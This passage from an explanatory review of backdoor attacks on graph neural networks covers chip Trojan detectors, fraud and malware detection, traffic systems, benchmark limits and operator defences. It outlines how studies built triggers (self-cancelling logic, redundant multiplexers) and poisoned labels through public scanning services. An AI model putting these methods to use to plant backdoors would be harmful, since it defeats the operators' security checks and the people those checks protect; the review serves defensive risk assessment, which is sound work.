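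None of the three methods certifies a model against attacks that add nodes, such as UGBA and DPGBA, although adding nodes is often easy for an outsider. Gosch and colleagues list one earlier certificate for node classification, which allows for added nodes, but only in the training graph. They describe certification against changes to a graph's structure as an open problem.

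## What does this mean for a graph neural network in real use?

Researchers have worked out backdoor attacks in most detail for chip design, where a backdoor could hide malicious circuits from the GNN that searches for them. In fraud detection, malware detection, chemistry and road traffic, the evidence comes from small public datasets or hypothetical examples. None of the studies discussed here documents a backdoor attack on a GNN in real use.

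### Hiding malicious circuits in chips

Chip companies buy many ready-made circuits from other firms. A dishonest supplier could include a hardware Trojan, a hidden change that leaks secrets or disrupts the chip. GNN4TJ, an open-source detector, turns a circuit's design file into a graph and labels the whole graph as infected or Trojan-free. A related tool, GNN4IP, compares two circuits to find stolen designs.

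*PoisonedGNN* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on both tools. Hiding a Trojan takes two dishonest parties. The chip company pays a cloud provider to train its detector, and the provider plants the backdoor. An accomplice then sells the company a circuit that contains both a Trojan and the trigger. The company tests the detector on other circuits before accepting it, much like the user in *BadNets*.

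Alrahis and colleagues make the trigger by adding logic that cancels itself out, since flipping a bit an even number of times leaves it unchanged. This changes the graph but not what the circuit computes. A random subgraph would not work as the trigger, because rewiring a circuit at random usually breaks it, for example by connecting two outputs to the same wire. The added logic also has to switch during ordinary tests, because testers look for parts that rarely switch.

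The attack on GNN4TJ had an average success rate of 83% when the trigger was 20% of the circuit's size, and 100% when it was 30%. Against GNN4IP, a trigger of only 2% was enough for a 100% success rate, but the attacker had to poison 60% of the training data.

The Trojan results come from three test sets of five, five and eight circuits. They suggest that a careful company would often notice the attack. Detectors without a backdoor classified an average of 82.5% of the untouched circuits correctly. Detectors with a backdoor averaged 57% when the trigger was a fifth of the circuit's size and 78% when it was half, so the backdoor was well hidden only when the trigger was very large.

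In a follow-up, *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023) train a second network to recognise the trigger and overrule the detector. The combined system matched the original accuracy and the attack reached a success rate of 100%, but again only with triggers half the size of the circuit. For the attack to work, a company that had specified the detector's design would also have to overlook the extra network.

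The most recent attack, *GRAFT* (Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao, 2026), looks for small patterns of three to five nodes that are rare or missing in the circuit graphs and adds them at influential places. The trigger consists of multiplexers, switches that pass on one of several inputs. If the inputs are identical, the output is the same whichever one a switch selects. *GRAFT* reports no change in function after running 100,000 inputs through the altered circuits.

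GRAFT's success rate in hiding Trojans was 98% to 100%, even with only 5% of the training circuits poisoned. The datasets have 29 circuits each, so 5% is about one circuit, which is surprisingly little for a model to learn a backdoor from. The triggers might also partly confuse a detector without a backdoor, but the paper includes no test of this. The paper's claim that multiplexers look more natural than the repeated bit flips in *PoisonedGNN* is also untested, as no detector was run on either.

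Alrahis and colleagues tested two defences. Randomised smoothing made the detector useless, because the sampled pieces of a circuit missed the Trojan and the model labelled everything Trojan-free. Retraining on clean circuits removed the backdoor on two of the three datasets when it ran as long as the original training, and on none when it ran a quarter as long. A company able to do the full retraining would have little need for the cloud provider.

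A simpler defence may be to simplify each circuit with standard software before giving it to the detector. Alrahis and colleagues found that this software removes their trigger completely, because the added logic does nothing. They did not test a detector on the simplified circuits, and they expect attackers could design triggers that survive. GRAFT's multiplexers are also redundant, so the same step would probably remove them.

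### What outsiders can do in other applications

Outsiders have quite different opportunities in each application. The answers in the three middle columns are partly inferences from how such systems usually work.

| Application | Can they add nodes or links? | Can they influence labels? | Can they present the trigger later? | Closest test of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security | In circuits they supply | If they run the training or supply the data | Yes, as a supplier | Public benchmark circuits |
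| Fraud detection | Usually, with new accounts | Partly, by behaving well at first | Yes, with their own accounts | Public Bitcoin and Twitter graphs |
| Malware detection | Yes, in their own programs | Yes, through public scanning services | Yes, by releasing a program | 211 Android apps and 1,361 Windows programs |
| Molecular properties | In molecules they contribute | Rarely, if laboratories supply the labels | Only if someone screens their molecule | Public sets of molecules |
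| Vehicle networks | By faking messages or hacking sensors | Possibly, where sensor readings serve as labels | Yes, with the same access | Trajectory prediction, a field that uses GNNs among other models |

In fraud detection, presenting the trigger can take very little effort. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) gives the example of a cryptocurrency network in which the backdoor involves a trigger account and a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. An attacker only has to use the same contract as the trigger account to look legitimate. *HeteroBA* (Li and Xiao, 2025) suggests that an attacker could open a fake bank account in a customer's name and connect it to the transaction history. Both examples illustrate a possible attack and do not show that it works against a bank.

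Xi and colleagues ran the test closest to real use, on a public graph of 5,664 Bitcoin transactions, but they gave the attacker access to the whole graph and the classifier. Dai and colleagues also let the attacker see the training data, as most poisoning studies do. Seeing the training data is realistic for a public blockchain, where anyone can download the transactions, but not for a bank whose customers see only their own payments.

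A fraudster may not need a backdoor. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated gangs that add nodes to make their members look honest. The study used five real-world graphs, covering spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud, and its attack outperformed earlier ones of its kind. The attack used adversarial examples, so the gangs did not have to influence a model's training.

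Malware authors probably have the most freedom, because they write the program that the GNN examines. However, *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (2023) points out that removing nodes or edges from a program's graph would stop the program from working. Adding calls that do nothing avoids this problem, as Xi and colleagues showed on real Android apps.

Outsiders can also influence malware labels. Many datasets take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 antivirus engines on each file. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) hid small files that antivirus engines recognise as malicious inside harmless apps. On average, 20 engines then flagged each app, enough for many researchers to count it as malware. In tests with about 40,000 apps, poisoning 0.015% of the training data (six apps in a set of 40,000) could make a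 detector misjudge one chosen harmless app.

This attack uses no trigger and gets harmless apps labelled as malicious, whereas a malware author wants malware to pass as harmless. Such an author might instead publish harmless apps that contain a trigger and wait for them to be labelled harmless, as in a clean-label attack. The GTA tests on malware started from a model that the attacker had altered, so they do not show whether an attack through public labels would work.

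Molecular property prediction gives outsiders the fewest opportunities. An attacker could publish a poisoned dataset or a backdoored pre-trained model, but the attack works only if somebody later screens a molecule that contains the trigger. A supplier might want a toxic compound to pass the screen, but the compound would have to exist and still work with the trigger in its structure, and a laboratory test could expose the wrong prediction.

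*Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes but does not test a hypothetical attack on traffic lights. The attacker adds an artificial pattern of vehicle groups to the training data and labels the congested road as free-flowing. Later, the attacker recreates the pattern with fake vehicle messages or hacked roadside sensors, and the system shortens the green light.

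*Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) tests a backdoor on models for self-driving cars. These models predict a vehicle's path as a set of coordinates, not a class, so the usual attack success rate does not apply and the paper has to adapt its measures. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) uses data from networks of 207 to 325 real road sensors, but tests adversarial examples rather than backdoors. Training the models on data altered by one attack helped against that attack but was nearly useless against another designed around the physics of traffic.

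Yang and colleagues wrote in a March 2025 survey of vehicle networks that only academic research had revealed backdoor threats. The lack of known cases outside research is weak reassurance, because a successful backdoor looks like an ordinary mistake on a few accounts or files, and a company that found one might not disclose it.

### From benchmarks to live systems

The tests of PRAETORIAN and CoGBD both used Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Three of these are citation graphs, and the largest has 169,343 nodes, while a large payment network may have millions of accounts. The experimenters also chose the attack, so they knew how many nodes it had poisoned and could check whether a defence worked, whereas an operator does not know whether there is an attack.

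Real graphs also change over time. Yang and colleagues, who designed PRAETORIAN, used 80% of each graph for training and 20% for testing, so both parts came from the same fixed dataset. In a live system, honest customers may start to behave in new ways, and a defence that looks for unusual nodes could mistake them for triggers. Yang and colleagues warn that PRAETORIAN might flag well-connected nodes, minority patterns or regions where the data has shifted. In a payment network, a large shop could be one of those well-connected nodes.

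Low homophily may cause similar problems. The BA-Logic attack worked on four low-homophily graphs, but defences have rarely been tested on such graphs. Fraud detection needs these tests because a link between dissimilar accounts may be genuine.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate the danger. A real attacker may be unable to see the training graph and may have to get past identity checks and fixed rules that no benchmark includes, so a 95% success rate on Cora does not measure the risk to a bank.

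Most defences for single nodes need the training data and a new round of training, so they do not help a user who has only downloaded a finished model. They also take time. Yang and colleagues report these costs for PRAETORIAN:

| Graph | Nodes | Time to find suspicious nodes | Time to retrain | Peak graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 43 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.8 GB |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 12 minutes | 2 seconds | 4.5 GB |
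| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 27 minutes | 16 seconds | 10.7 GB |

Checking a graph of ten million accounts would take about 26 hours at OGB-arxiv's rate per node. This estimate is rough because Pubmed took nearly four times as long per node. Yang and colleagues suggest checking only the parts of a graph that have changed, but report no test of this. XGBD is also slow for models that label whole graphs when it uses its default explanation tool.

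Retraining took only seconds in these tests, but an operator would have to check and approve the new model. If the graph changes every day, the operator must decide how often retraining and checking are worthwhile.

### What an operator can do now

Planting test triggers, using several detectors and keeping trusted labels all have some experimental support. The way the attacks work suggests that recording where data came from, limiting the influence of new accounts and keeping human review would also help, but none of the studies discussed here tested these three measures against a GNN backdoor.

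RIGBD performed very differently in two groups' tests, which is a good reason for operators to try a defence on their own data. To do this, the operator poisons a copy of the training data with test triggers from a known attack, trains a model in the usual way and measures the attack's success rate. The operator should also try the same triggers on a model trained on data without them, to separate the backdoor's effect from that of the trigger alone. A good result shows only that the system can handle the triggers tested, and the original data may still contain others.

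Detectors used together should look for different signals. DShield and PRAETORIAN did much worse against some attacks when their designers removed one of the signals they combine. Flagging nodes for inspection is safer than deleting them automatically, because edge pruning made some feature attacks stronger.

Using more detectors also produces more false alarms. If three detectors each wrongly flag 3% of honest accounts, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag 8.7% of honest accounts, or about 87,000 in a network with a million. Staff could first review the roughly 2,600 that two or more detectors flag, but this would delay finding an attack that only one detector can catch.

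Staff can build a trusted set by verifying the labels of a small number of examples and storing them where outsiders cannot change them. In a large graph, they also need to check the examples' neighbours. The operator can use this set to measure accuracy for each class and, if it is large enough, to retrain a suspect model. The results on circuits support retraining but also show that it can fail. Good accuracy on trusted examples cannot rule out a backdoor, because those examples contain no trigger.

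The operator should record the source and date of every node, link and label. If a supplier proves dishonest, the operator can then remove everything it supplied and train again, although the records do not detect an attack. Given Lan and colleagues' results, such records are especially sensible for labels from public services. Lan and colleagues also found that existing defences against poisoning could lower a malware detector's performance too much for practical use, so filtering bad data afterwards may not be enough.

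Giving less weight to links from new accounts reduces a trigger's influence. If the model averages an account's features with those of two ordinary neighbours and one trigger node, halving the weight of links from accounts less than a month old cuts the trigger's share from 25% to 14%. But an attacker can wait a month or use more extreme features, and fraud rings often consist of new accounts, so the lower weight could also hide real fraud. It may be better to run the model with and without recent links and have someone review any account that changes from "fraudulent" to "honest" when those links are included.

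Human review matters most for decisions where a mistake is expensive, such as approving a large payment or a circuit for manufacture. The reviewer needs evidence beyond the model's score, such as identity documents or a laboratory test. Reviewing only flagged cases would miss the attacker's, because the backdoor is designed to stop the model from flagging them, so staff also need to check some approved cases at random. If a backdoor lets 50 fraudulent accounts through and staff check 1% of all approvals, they have about a 39% chance of examining at least one fraudulent account. Checking 5% raises the chance to 92%.
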